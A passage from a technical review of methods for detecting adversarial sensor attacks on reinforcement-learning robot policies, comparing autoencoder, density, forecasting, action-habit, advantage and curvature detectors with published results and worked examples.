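$$L=\lVert o_t-\tilde{o}_t\rVert^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\sigma_t^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction term, which penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second is the regularisation term. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one number in the code, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. This is zero for a code number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which carries no information about the observation, and about 6.3 for one with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1. Each precise detail the network stores therefore increases the penalty, which discourages it from memorising individual observations and pushes it towards the regularities of normal walking.

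The detector raises an alarm when the largest difference between any number in the observation and its rebuilt value passes a threshold $C$:

$$\max_i\,\lvert \tilde{o}_{t,i}-o_{t,i}\rvert > C$$

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input too well to be useful as a detector. Suppose the true knee angle is 0.40 and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 reports 0.50. If the decoder still produces about 0.40, the difference of about 0.10 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, and the detector flags the attack. But if the code can hold enough detail, the network may copy the false 0.50 to its output, and the detector misses the attack.

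Taking the largest difference also helps detect attacks on a few inputs, whose effect an average would dilute, but it makes false alarms more likely for longer observations. If each clean number had an independent 0.01% chance of passing the threshold, an observation of 17 numbers would raise a false alarm 0.17% of the time, and one of 376 numbers would do so 3.7% of the time.

The detector's network trained only on unattacked observations, so all four attack families from the first section were new to it. However, according to the paper's appendix, Xiong and colleagues tuned the detector's threshold to miss almost no attacks, which requires attacked data. Their results therefore don't show how well a threshold chosen from clean data alone would have worked.

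The denoiser did train on two attacks, the opposite attack and the Q-function attack. The team could compute both from recorded clean observations, whereas the optimal and enchanting attacks would have required running the robot under attack to collect data. They then tested the complete defence on all four. The denoiser's average error on the two attacks it had not trained on was usually close to its error on the two it had, but for the TD3 walker it rose from about 0.03 to between 0.042 and 0.045.

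### Results on five simulated walkers

The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid, each with one policy trained by TD3 and one by PPO. Observations ranged from 11 numbers for the hopper to 376 for the humanoid. The defence raised the total reward in all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack. The table shows the attack that left each defended robot with its lowest reward.

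| Robot and policy | No attack, no defence | Worst attack on the defended robot | Reward without defence | Reward with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 | Opposite | 390 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,206 | Opposite | 271 | 2,615 |
| Walker, TD3 | 4,719 | Opposite | 751 | 4,005 |
| Walker, PPO | 4,007 | Optimal | −38 | 1,393 |
| Half-cheetah, TD3 | 9,790 | Optimal | 1,017 | 8,174 |
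| Half-cheetah, PPO | 8,069 | Optimal | 833 | 3,765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 | Q-function | −46 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 | Q-function | −157 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 | Q-function | 454 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,568 | Enchanting | 396 | 1,695 |

Xiong and colleagues also compared the defence with ATLA, which trains a policy against a learned attacker. Their defence earned more reward than ATLA in 6 of the 10 cases when averaged over the four attacks, and in 5 of the 10 on the worst attack.

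The detectors themselves scored well. On clean runs, eight of the ten classified 99% of readings correctly and the other two 95%. Under attack, the F1 score was at least 0.93 in 38 of the 40 cases. The two exceptions were both for the TD3 hopper, at 0.82 under the opposite attack and 0.88 under the optimal attack. The detectors missed fewer than 4% of altered readings in 35 cases and at most 8% in the other five. (The paper's text assigns the two low scores to the PPO hopper and puts the remaining miss rates below 4%, but its results table gives the figures used here.)

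False alarms kept the F1 score down to 0.82, since the detector missed essentially no altered readings. That score implies a precision of about 70%, so about three in ten alarms were false. At the 1% false-alarm rate measured on clean runs, precision would be this low only if about 2% of all readings were altered. If the share was larger, the detector raised false alarms more often once an attack had begun. This is plausible because a stumbling hopper reaches unfamiliar positions even when its sensors are accurate, and the detector's recurrent summary still contains the earlier false readings.

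Accurate detection did not always preserve the robot's reward. For the PPO ant, the F1 score was 0.99 under every attack and the miss rate rounded to zero. Yet the defended ant earned a reward of 1,042 under the Q-function attack, 18% of its normal reward, compared with 5,497 under the enchanting attack. The difference probably came from how the policy responded to the denoised readings after the alarm.

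These robots walked but did not have to navigate. Walking repeats the same cycle, so a modest recording covers most normal readings. A navigating robot keeps encountering new rooms and furniture arrangements, which makes its normal readings harder to learn.

Even at 95% clean accuracy, 5% of clean readings raise a false alarm, which at ten readings a second is an average of one every two seconds. A robot that stopped at every alarm would barely move, but this defence tolerates false alarms because each one only replaces a good reading with an estimate of it. Of the two robots with 95% accuracy, the PPO walker kept 99% of its normal reward and the TD3 half-cheetah kept 91%.

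### When the attacker knows about the detector

Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to both networks. For three of the four attacks, the attacker searched for a perturbation that would do harm after passing through the denoiser and would also keep the detector's largest difference small. For the optimal attack, they trained the attacking policy with the defence running. (Xiong and colleagues define the term for fooling the detector differently in the appendix and the main text, so it is unclear exactly which version they ran.)

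The defended robot earned less reward than it had against an unaware attacker in 16 of the 40 cases, the same in one and more in 23. The worst result was a 28% drop, from 3,516 to about 2,530, for the TD3 ant under the opposite attack.

Those 23 increases are a reason for caution. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker. If the adaptive attack does less harm than the ordinary one, the search for a good perturbation has failed. In the clearest example, the TD3 hopper's reward under the opposite attack rose by 63% to about 3,620, which is what it earned with no attack.

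Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the random draws inside both networks and to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together. Both explanations are plausible, but an attacker could average the gradient over many random draws and try different balances between the two aims. The 28% is therefore the largest loss this attack caused, and a better attack might cause a larger one. The published results include only rewards, so they don't show how many altered readings escaped detection.

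### Density estimates from Madrid

Villanueva and colleagues, who worked mainly in Madrid, deliberately avoided neural networks in their detectors, because an attacker may be able to fool two networks at once. They used density estimation, which measures how common readings like the new one were in normal operation. One version counts the recorded examples within a fixed distance of the new one:

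$$\text{density}\approx\frac{n}{N\,V}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples within that distance, $N$ is the number of recorded examples, and $V$ is the volume of the space searched. If $n = 0$, the recordings contain nothing similar.

Each example was a complete transition (state, action, next state and reward). This matters in Taxi, the task closest to navigation, where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid. The attack moved the taxi's reported position by one square. The false position is usually an ordinary square, but the transition can reveal the attack, because a taxi that has just driven one square north can't be two squares north of where it started.

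The team recorded 500 runs of each policy, making it choose a random action 10% of the time. Without these random actions, a single missed attack could push the policy off its usual path, and the detector would then mistake every accurate reading for another attack. The alarm threshold was the lowest density of any recorded transition.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean readings that raise no alarm. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The attack added noise at about half the steps, chosen at random.

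| Detector | Acrobot | Cart Pole | Mountain Car | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour count (DBSCAN) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian mixture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Kernel density | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

(Acrobot is a two-part arm that must swing itself upwards, and Mountain Car is a weak car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill.)

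These figures use the scaling that generally worked better for each task, and the choice had a large effect. Under an attack timed for moments when the policy predicted a high return, the neighbour count scored 1.00 in Cart Pole with the 0-to-1 scaling, but 0.50 with scaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team also tried several settings for some detectors and reported the best. The thresholds came from normal data alone, but an engineer without attacked data would not have known which scaling or settings to choose.

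The attacks were also easier than their names suggest. Villanueva and colleagues describe gradient methods such as FGSM, but their policies were lookup tables, and the perturbations in the experiment were random noise or, in Taxi, a shift of one square. The three attacks differed only in timing, so the study tested detection of attacks with new timing but not of perturbations aimed at the policy.

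During the detection test, the software restored the true state after every alarm. When the software had to estimate the state instead, the Gaussian mixture, which describes normal data as a set of overlapping clusters, did much worse. In Cart Pole, when the attack added noise at random moments, the policy did worse with this defence than with none. Villanueva and colleagues think the model had fitted the normal transitions so closely that it flagged small errors in the estimated states as attacks.

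### Eleven detectors on a simulated highway

*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a study led from the University of Cagliari around 2023, used aimed attacks on a neural-network policy. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained the policy to drive a simulated car on a highway. It received a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, and could change lane to either side, speed up, slow down or carry on.

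The attacker used projected gradient descent, an iterative method like BIM, to force constant braking, constant acceleration or repeated lane changes. The detectors were trained only on normal driving, so both the aim and the method of the attacks were new to them.

The detectors used the activations of the policy's two hidden layers instead of examining the vehicle list directly. These activations are 512 numbers that the policy had already computed in choosing its action. An attack has to change them to change the action, but a careful enough attack could make them resemble the activations of ordinary braking.

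Pintor and colleagues took one random step from each of 1,500 normal episodes, which avoids the near-duplicates that overlapping windows produce. They trained eleven detectors on 500 of these steps and tested them on the other 1,000, plus 1,000 attacked steps for each behaviour. The detectors were standard methods from a software library, run with default settings, so unlike in Madrid, the attacks did not influence the settings.

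| Detectors | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Eight methods, including nearest neighbours, one-class support vector machine and principal component analysis | 1.00 |
| Isolation forest | 0.99 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.94 |
| Histogram-based detection | 0.90–0.91 |

Principal component analysis works here by finding a flat surface that lies close to the normal data and scoring each reading by its distance from it. (Wu and colleagues describe Xiang's 2018 path-finding method in similar terms, but the survey that Xiang co-wrote describes the obstacle-scoring procedure from the previous section.)

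These areas apply only to the strongest attack tested, which had a budget of 3.0 in the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes) on inputs that run from 0 to 1. If the list held five vehicles with four numbers each, that budget would allow every number to change by about 0.67, two thirds of the full range. Near-perfect detection of such large changes is little evidence that the detectors would catch subtle ones.

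The study's crash test also covers weaker attacks, with budgets from 0.5 upwards. Pintor and colleagues set the support vector machine to a 10% false-alarm rate and ended the simulation at the first alarm, as if the car had reached the emergency lane. They report that this prevented crashes. However, an episode could last 40 steps, and if false alarms were independent from step to step, only 1.5% of clean drives of that length would finish without one. An alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would also prevent many crashes, because it would end most drives early. The test needed a comparison with such a random alarm and a count of how many clean drives the detector allowed to finish.

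Neither the Cagliari nor the Madrid study tested an attacker who tried to evade the detector.

### Navigating robots since 2025

Recent tests of detectors trained on normal data on real navigating robots have covered failures instead of attacks. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) used a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, with a policy that had learned to follow paths by imitating 30 hours of recorded driving by human operators. The detector had to detect situations missing from those recordings, such as a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or a person suddenly appearing close by.

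Their method places the detector inside the policy. They retrain the policy with a regularisation term, like the one in Xiong's autoencoder, that keeps the internal code for familiar images close to a standard normal distribution. During operation, they use the size of that term as the alarm score. Because the same code also determines the robot's movement, the score should respond mainly to differences that matter for steering.

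They compared this with detectors that rebuild the camera image. Those detectors struggled to notice blocked paths with few visual features, probably because a blank wall is easy to rebuild however close it is. A phantom wall in a depth image could escape them for the same reason. One of them also raised false alarms at harmless fine texture. The new method sometimes raised the alarm too early near chairs and tables. With its recovery movements added, the robot completed a 300-metre indoor and outdoor route without human help.

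Their method of setting the threshold is also useful for attack detection. They cut clean drives into segments of equal length and compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step. For each segment in a second set of clean drives, they record the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average. They then choose the allowance $w$ so that this amount exceeds $w$ in only a chosen share of segments. The detector raises an alarm only when the score is above $\mu_t+w$.

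The segment method controls false alarms per segment instead of per reading. Suppose a segment has 50 readings and lasts five seconds. With a 5% false-alarm rate on each reading and independent errors, 92% of clean segments would contain at least one false alarm. With the segment method set to 5%, about 5% would, even if errors within a segment are correlated. That is still about 36 segments with false alarms per hour.

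The guarantee holds only while new drives resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) reports that in off-road driving, detectors based on reconstruction error can classify unfamiliar but passable ground as impassable. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses a narrower setting, a robot reaching for a door handle. Its detector raises an alarm when the current image differs too much from even the most similar image from normal runs. Collecting enough normal images in advance is much easier for a single door than for every place a navigating robot may visit.

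## Can the robot's predictions and decisions expose a false reading?

Detectors that learn only what normal readings look like need recordings from everywhere the robot may go. The robot's movements offer a check that depends less on the place. If a wall is 2.0 metres ahead and the robot drives 0.2 metres towards it, the next reading should be 1.8 metres, whether the robot is in an office or a warehouse. If the scanner reports 3.0 metres instead, a detector that forecasts each reading would register the error directly. The error may also show up in the policy's decisions, or in how those decisions change when the detector shifts the reading slightly.

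### Forecasting the next frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector for policies that play video games. It works as follows:

1. A network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and the actions that the policy took.
2. The policy processes the predicted frame and gives each possible action a probability.
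3. The policy does the same with the frame it actually received.
4. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

The total is the ℓ₁ distance:

$$D=\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid o^{\text{pred}}_t)-\pi(a\mid o^{\text{rec}}_t)\big|$$

It runs from 0, when the policy would behave identically on both frames, to 2, when it would never choose the same action.

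Comparing the pixels of the two frames would be simpler but would probably miss the attacks in this study, which changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one grey level in an ordinary 256-level image, and a frame predictor probably makes larger errors on clean frames. The attacker still has to change the policy's action to do harm, so a difference too small to detect in the pixels can be large in the actions.

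In the wall example, suppose the policy starts turning away from walls at 2 metres. At the predicted distance of 1.8 metres, it turns with probability 0.80 and drives straight with probability 0.20. At the received distance of 3.0 metres, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is $D$ = 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, which clearly raises an alarm. If the policy instead drives straight whenever the wall is more than 1 metre away, both readings lead to the same action, so $D$ is close to zero and the detector misses the 1.2-metre error. The miss does no harm at that step, but the false reading becomes part of the history used for the next forecast.

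### Five games and a later retest

Lin and colleagues trained three policies each for Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-function and picks the action with the highest value. For each game, they trained the frame predictor on a million frames recorded while the policy made a random move 30% of the time.

The attacker knew the policy's internal numbers but not that a detector was running. The team tested FGSM, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a very small change that alters the output. None of the three was used to build the detector, so they all counted as unknown attacks. The attacker attacked at each step with a probability of one half.

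The comparison included three detectors designed for image classifiers:

- **Feature squeezing:** compares the output for an image with the output for a smoothed copy.
- **Autoencoder:** uses the same network design as the frame predictor, but without the actions.
- **Dropout:** switches off random parts of the policy network 30 times and measures how much the output varies.

Lin and colleagues report that visual foresight compared favourably with all three in every game. They published precision-recall curves but no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. They also counted only attacks that changed the policy's action, because including failed attacks could have inflated the scores. This is sensible, but it suits a detector that measures changes in action.

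In another test, the attacker altered 200 frames in a row. Although the predictor had to use altered frames, the distance stayed high enough to identify the periods under attack. Lin and colleagues argue that a perturbation aimed at the policy has little effect on a different network that predicts frames. Detection still depended heavily on the quality of the forecasts, and in Pong it improved as the team trained the predictor more.

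Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, later rebuilt the defence and tested it against universal perturbations. An attacker computes such a pattern in advance and adds it to each frame in about 0.03 milliseconds. The table shows average Pong scores at ε = 0.01, where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a total defeat. After an alarm, the policy kept playing, using the predicted frame.

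| Attack | No defence | Visual foresight |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, recomputed for every input | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Fixed patterns, one for each of the policy's four input frames | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| One fixed pattern for all frames | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| Averaged FGSM gradients, recomputed for each game | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| Averaged FGSM gradients, computed once | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The results may be poor because a frame predictor copies a constant pattern into its forecast, as it would copy background scenery, so the policy makes the same mistake on the observed and predicted frames. That alone would not explain why averaged gradients did so much more damage than the other fixed patterns. The scores also combine detection with recovery, so a low score could come from a missed attack or a poor predicted frame.

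Predicting the next frame would be harder for a robot's camera than in Pong, where the whole court is always on the screen. When a robot rounds a corner, its next frame contains surfaces that no earlier frame showed. Lin and colleagues limit the method to games and controlled physical settings, where an accurate predictor is feasible.

### Forecasts that include their own uncertainty

A fixed limit on the residual does not account for how accurate each forecast is likely to be. Learned dynamics models can estimate this. They predict the next state from the current state and action, usually as a short list of positions and speeds rather than an image.

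Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used a recurrent network that makes forecasts from earlier states and monitored its errors. Haider and colleagues followed in 2023 with PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which uses several networks trained on the same task. Each network gives a mean $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$ for the next value. For $M$ equally weighted networks whose average forecast is $\bar\mu$, the combined variance is

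$$\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term covers noise that the networks expect. The second covers disagreement between them, which tends to grow where training data were scarce.

Suppose five networks all forecast 1.8 metres for the wall, each with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The received 3.0 metres is then 24 standard deviations away. In an unfamiliar glass atrium, the same networks might forecast 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 metres. The combined standard deviation rises to 57 centimetres, and the same reading is only 2.1 standard deviations from the average forecast. Allowing for uncertainty therefore prevents some false alarms in new places, but it also gives an attacker more freedom there. (PEDM does not use this simple ratio. It draws sample forecasts from the ensemble and measures their errors.)

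In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis and colleagues describe both detectors and report that PEDM beat its rivals in almost all of Haider's tests with altered physics, such as stronger gravity. On Danesh and Fern's older tests, PEDM tied with their recurrent network.

They object that such tests mostly use noise that is independent from step to step, or a change that stays constant. Dust on a lens produces related errors in consecutive readings, which may barely affect the difference between one reading and the next. In the wall example, a detector that accepts 3.0 metres forecasts 2.8 metres for the next step. An attacker who keeps adding 1.2 metres then reports 2.8 metres, so the alarm ends after one reading, as it did for the physics sum on the Amigobot.

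To test for this weakness, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies with random sensor noise. At a random moment in each test episode, they made each noise value depend on the value one or two steps earlier. They aimed to change the pattern of the noise but not its strength.

PEDM's average area under the ROC curve was 0.59, little better than guessing. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from the last ten observations, such as peaks and correlations, and scores them with isolation forests. It did best in 17 of the 18 tests with altered observations. The table shows the range of results for Cart Pole when both detectors use a cumulative sum to raise alarms.

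| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.51–0.62 | 79–199 |
| DEXTER | 0.81–0.93 | 13–23 |

PEDM was still better at detecting abrupt changes. For severe faults in Cart Pole's actions and physics, its area was 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. A robot would need both if it could encounter a sudden phantom wall and a slowly drifting mirror image, although their simulations included neither.

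### How much does knowing the action help?

Recent detectors still use small world models, networks that predict how a situation will develop. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines a learned transition model with a threshold-setting method that offers statistical guarantees. *DEEDEE* (2025) aims to make this kind of detection fast and scalable.

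*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. The tasks included a lunar lander, three walking or running machines and a miniature version of Breakout. The researchers injected four kinds of fault into the episodes.

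The new detector uses one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one. It measures how unusual the difference between the two likelihoods is for that point in an episode, then averages the result over the last 20 steps. It had the highest average area under the ROC curve, 0.958, and took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 microseconds for PEDM.

Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping the backward model, because a version with only the forward model had a statistically similar area and raised the alarm sooner. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the area by 0.040 for faults of medium severity. Giving the models the action raised the area by only 0.010 across all severities, but it also cut the delay by six steps.

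One likely reason for that small gain is that a fixed policy usually takes the same action in the same state, so the state already contains most of the information. Poor test design can make the action look more useful than it is. In a pilot with one policy and no correction for the natural drift in scores during an episode, the action seemed to add 0.09. In the team's previous benchmark, correcting for this drift reduced an older detector's area from 0.90 to 0.54.

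Even the new detector would need a stricter rule before its alarms could be used to stop a robot. At a threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, it flagged 12.8% of clean ones. At ten readings a second, that is more than one false alarm per second.

### Monitoring the sequence of actions

A detector can also ignore the readings and monitor only what the policy does. Tekgul and colleagues noticed that a policy's actions follow habits. After one action, each possible next action has a fairly stable probability, and an attack disrupts these probabilities. Their Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) works in three stages:

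1. It counts how often each action follows each other action in clean episodes.
2. It runs more clean episodes, compares their action patterns with those counts, and sets a threshold that clean episodes seldom exceed.
3. During operation, it updates the pattern for the current episode and raises an alarm if the difference stays above the threshold for long enough.

It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that after driving straight, a robot normally drives straight again 90% of the time and turns left or right 5% of the time each. Under a sustained attack, these figures change to 60%, 20% and 20%. The divergence of the attacked pattern from the normal one is

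$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+2\times0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}\approx0.31$$

A single odd action barely changes the divergence. If 100 choices after driving straight include 89 more straight moves, 5 left turns and 6 right turns, the divergence is about 0.001. In the wall example, the false reading of 3.0 metres makes the robot drive straight when it should have turned. Driving straight is its most common action, so one such mistake would not set off an alarm.

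Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ on policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. It detected all five attacks in Pong without error. In Freeway, it had perfect precision and recall in 12 of 15 combinations of policy and attack. Some attacks there changed the action at only 20% to 30% of steps, which left less for the detector to find. AD³ did worse in Breakout, where an attacked policy often lost before the detector had collected enough actions.

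Like Xiong and colleagues, however, the team used attacked data to tune the detector, choosing the settings with the best F1 score.

The delay would be a serious problem on a robot. For one Pong policy, the detector ignored the first 400 steps and then examined windows of 200. At the TurtleBot3's seven scans a second, 400 steps would last 57 seconds, long enough to drive 11 metres. An attacker who needs only one bad turn beside a staircase could succeed before the detector started checking. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that AD³ assumes a persistent attack, and that an attacker could avoid detection by altering fewer steps.

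The method also requires a short list of actions. A wheeled robot that sets its speed and turning rate on a continuous scale would first need to group combinations of the two into actions such as "slow left".

### Rewards that differ from the forecast

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, used the difference between the return that a policy expected and what then happened. For a single step, this is the advantage:

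$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$$

The advantage is zero when the reward and the new situation are as good as the value function predicted. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the value function gives 5 for any distance up to 2 metres and 6 for 3 metres. The expected reading of 1.8 metres gives an advantage of 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0. A false reading of 3.0 metres gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.9, so the outcome looks better than predicted. If the attack then stops and the next reading is a true 1.6 metres, the advantage falls to 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.0. A detector that flagged only negative advantages would therefore react one step late, after the attack had stopped.

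The Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy contains two policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them. The master policy receives only the advantage of each policy, calculated over one or more recent steps. It learns its choices from rewards while the robot operates, without labels marking attacks.

In the main experiments, the attacker added random noise or a constant offset to the readings of a simulated balancing pole. The attack lasted 5,000 steps, followed by 10,000 clean steps. After some initial learning, the master policy mostly used different policies for the two periods. Havens and colleagues graph these choices but give no detection or false-alarm rate.

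The clearest results come from a different test, in which the software told the master policy when an attack was under way. After long attacks had stopped, a single policy earned 47% of the normal return, while the two-policy system earned 99%. This shows the value of keeping clean and attacked experience separate when detection is perfect, but the test did not measure how well the advantage detects an attack.

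The method can react to attacks that its designers never listed, but it may need to undergo long attacks before it learns how they affect the advantage. Havens and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot must receive an unexpected reward before it can react. If an attack causes a collision, that reward might be the collision penalty itself.

They assume that the attacker cannot alter the reward. A simulator can supply a trustworthy reward because it tracks the true position of every object. A real robot would have to estimate its progress and its distance from obstacles from sensor readings, possibly from the same sensors the attacker controls.

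### Testing the curvature around a reading

Detection methods based on prediction, action habits or advantages all need information from more than one step. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a test that needs only the current observation and the policy. The test measures how the policy's confidence in its action changes when the observation changes slightly.

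Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers on the received observation $o$. The cost is $J(o)=-\log\pi(a^*\mid o)$, which is low when the policy is confident. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ in a direction that raises the cost:

$$\eta=\epsilon_{\text{test}}\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o J)}{\lVert\nabla_o J\rVert_2}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ sets the size of the detector's own step and has nothing to do with the attacker's budget. The gradient gives a straight-line forecast of the new cost. The detector compares it with the actual cost:

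$$\mathcal{L}(o)=J(o+\eta)-\big[J(o)+\nabla_oJ\cdot\eta\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\eta^\top\nabla_o^2J\,\eta$$

The paper omits the factor ½, which affects only the scale. A negative result means the cost bends below the straight line. The detector raises an alarm when $\mathcal{L}(o)$ is too many standard deviations from its mean on clean observations.

Suppose the cost is 0.10 and the gradient-based forecast is 0.16 after the step. The actual cost might be 0.12 for a clean observation, giving $\mathcal{L}=-0.04$, and 0.17 for an attacked one, giving $\mathcal{L}=+0.01$. If clean results average −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attacked observation is five standard deviations above that average.

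Many attacks should change the curvature of the cost function because they search near the true observation for a point where the policy strongly prefers a wrong action. If the cost function still curves sharply downwards at some point, a small move one way or the other will lower the cost further, so the search continues. It tends to stop where little downward curvature is left. Training, by contrast, adjusts the policy's weights over many observations and does not move any single observation to such a point.

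Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this. They assume the attacker minimises the policy's loss for a chosen wrong action plus a penalty for distance from the true observation. At a local minimum, this sum cannot curve downwards in any direction, so if the penalty's upward curvature is at most $c$, the loss can curve downwards by at most $c$. The proof does not strictly cover FGSM, which takes one step and need not reach a minimum, so whether the idea extends to FGSM has to be judged from the experiments.

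The experiments covered six attacks in seven Atari games: River Raid, Road Runner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They compared the curvature test with a method that Roth and others published for image classifiers in 2019. That method adds random noise and measures how the relative preference for each output changes. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the games at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

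| Attack | Curvature test | Random-noise test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4–100% | 26.4–91.1% |
| Momentum FGSM (iterative) | 91.0–100% | 49.9–92.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 51.7–92.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 23.4–61.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 0.4–11.8% |
| Elastic net (favours changing fewer pixels) | 68.7–94.3% | 1.4–21.0% |

The test used no attacked observations to set its mean and standard deviation, so these are good results against unknown attack algorithms. FGSM had the highest detection rates, even though it fits the proof poorly. The detection rate also depended on the task. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was 98.8% in Road Runner and 71.3% in Robotank.

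All six algorithms nevertheless use the policy's gradients to search for a small change. A mirror involves no such search. If it makes the scanner report 3.0 metres, that reading may be one that would be correct in a larger room, with ordinary curvature around it. The test is therefore not especially likely to flag the wall example. It would be better suited to detecting an attacker who adjusts all 36 laser ranges by a few centimetres each.

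### Assumptions and computing costs

The methods place very different demands on a robot's computer.

| Method | Main assumption | Work per step | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight | The attack fools the policy but not the frame predictor | One frame prediction and one extra policy evaluation | Atari games |
| PEDM | The false reading disrupts the step from one state to the next | 222 microseconds in the tests by Mittag and colleagues | Simulated control tasks |
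| Forward and backward models | Faults produce unlikely transitions | 1.7 microseconds in the same tests | Simulated control tasks and a miniature game |
| AD³ | The attack lasts and changes the policy's habits | Updating counts and calculating one divergence | Atari games |
| Advantage hierarchy | The reward remains accurate | Value estimates for two policies and one choice by the master policy | Simulated control tasks |
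| Curvature test | The attacker found the reading through a local search | One gradient and two policy evaluations | Atari games |

The microsecond figures depend on the computer and the size of the state. For the curvature test, computing a gradient typically takes about twice as much work as evaluating the network, so the whole check takes roughly four times the computation of the policy alone. That should be practical for a small network with 36 distance inputs, but less so for a large vision model on a battery-powered robot.

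None of these experiments included a navigation task. Atari games are popular for such experiments because they make it easy to alter every frame and to record a million clean ones. But when a robot moves among people, its sensor readings change suddenly even without an attack, which may rarely happen in a game with fixed rules.

### When a person steps aside

Suppose the 2.0 metres in the example was the distance to a person standing in front of the wall. As the robot drives forward, the person steps aside, and the scanner correctly reports 3.0 metres to the wall behind. A forecast that ignored people would still be 1.8 metres, so the residual would be 1.2 metres, as in the attack. The policy's action would also change by the same amount, so $D$ would again be 1.5 and the advantage 0.9. A detector that uses only $D$ and the robot's own actions cannot distinguish the two cases, because its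 inputs are identical.

Waiting for more readings of the same kind may not expose a false reading. If the person has gone, the next distances are 2.8 and 2.6 metres. An attacker who keeps adding 1.2 metres to the true distance produces the same sequence, until the robot hits the wall while its scanner reads 1.2 metres.

The rest of the scan could show whether the longer reading is false. A person who steps out of one beam enters the beams beside it, so some distances should become shorter as this one becomes longer. A predictor trained on recordings of people could learn this pattern, and would then treat a 1.2-metre increase as more suspicious when nobody appears in the neighbouring beams. However, a person who leaves through a side door between two scans would produce the same readings.

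## Where do learned detectors fail outside their training conditions?

A learned detector can raise an alarm when nobody is attacking the robot, for example when a person steps out of a laser beam. A new building, a dirty lens or a software update can also cause false alarms, because each changes the robot's normal readings after the detector was trained. The detector may also miss attacks after such a change, either because false readings now look ordinary or because an engineer loosens the threshold to stop the false alarms.

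### How harmless changes reach the detector

Many detectors trained on normal driving learn how likely a short record of it is. For one observation, the action that followed and the next observation, that probability is a product:

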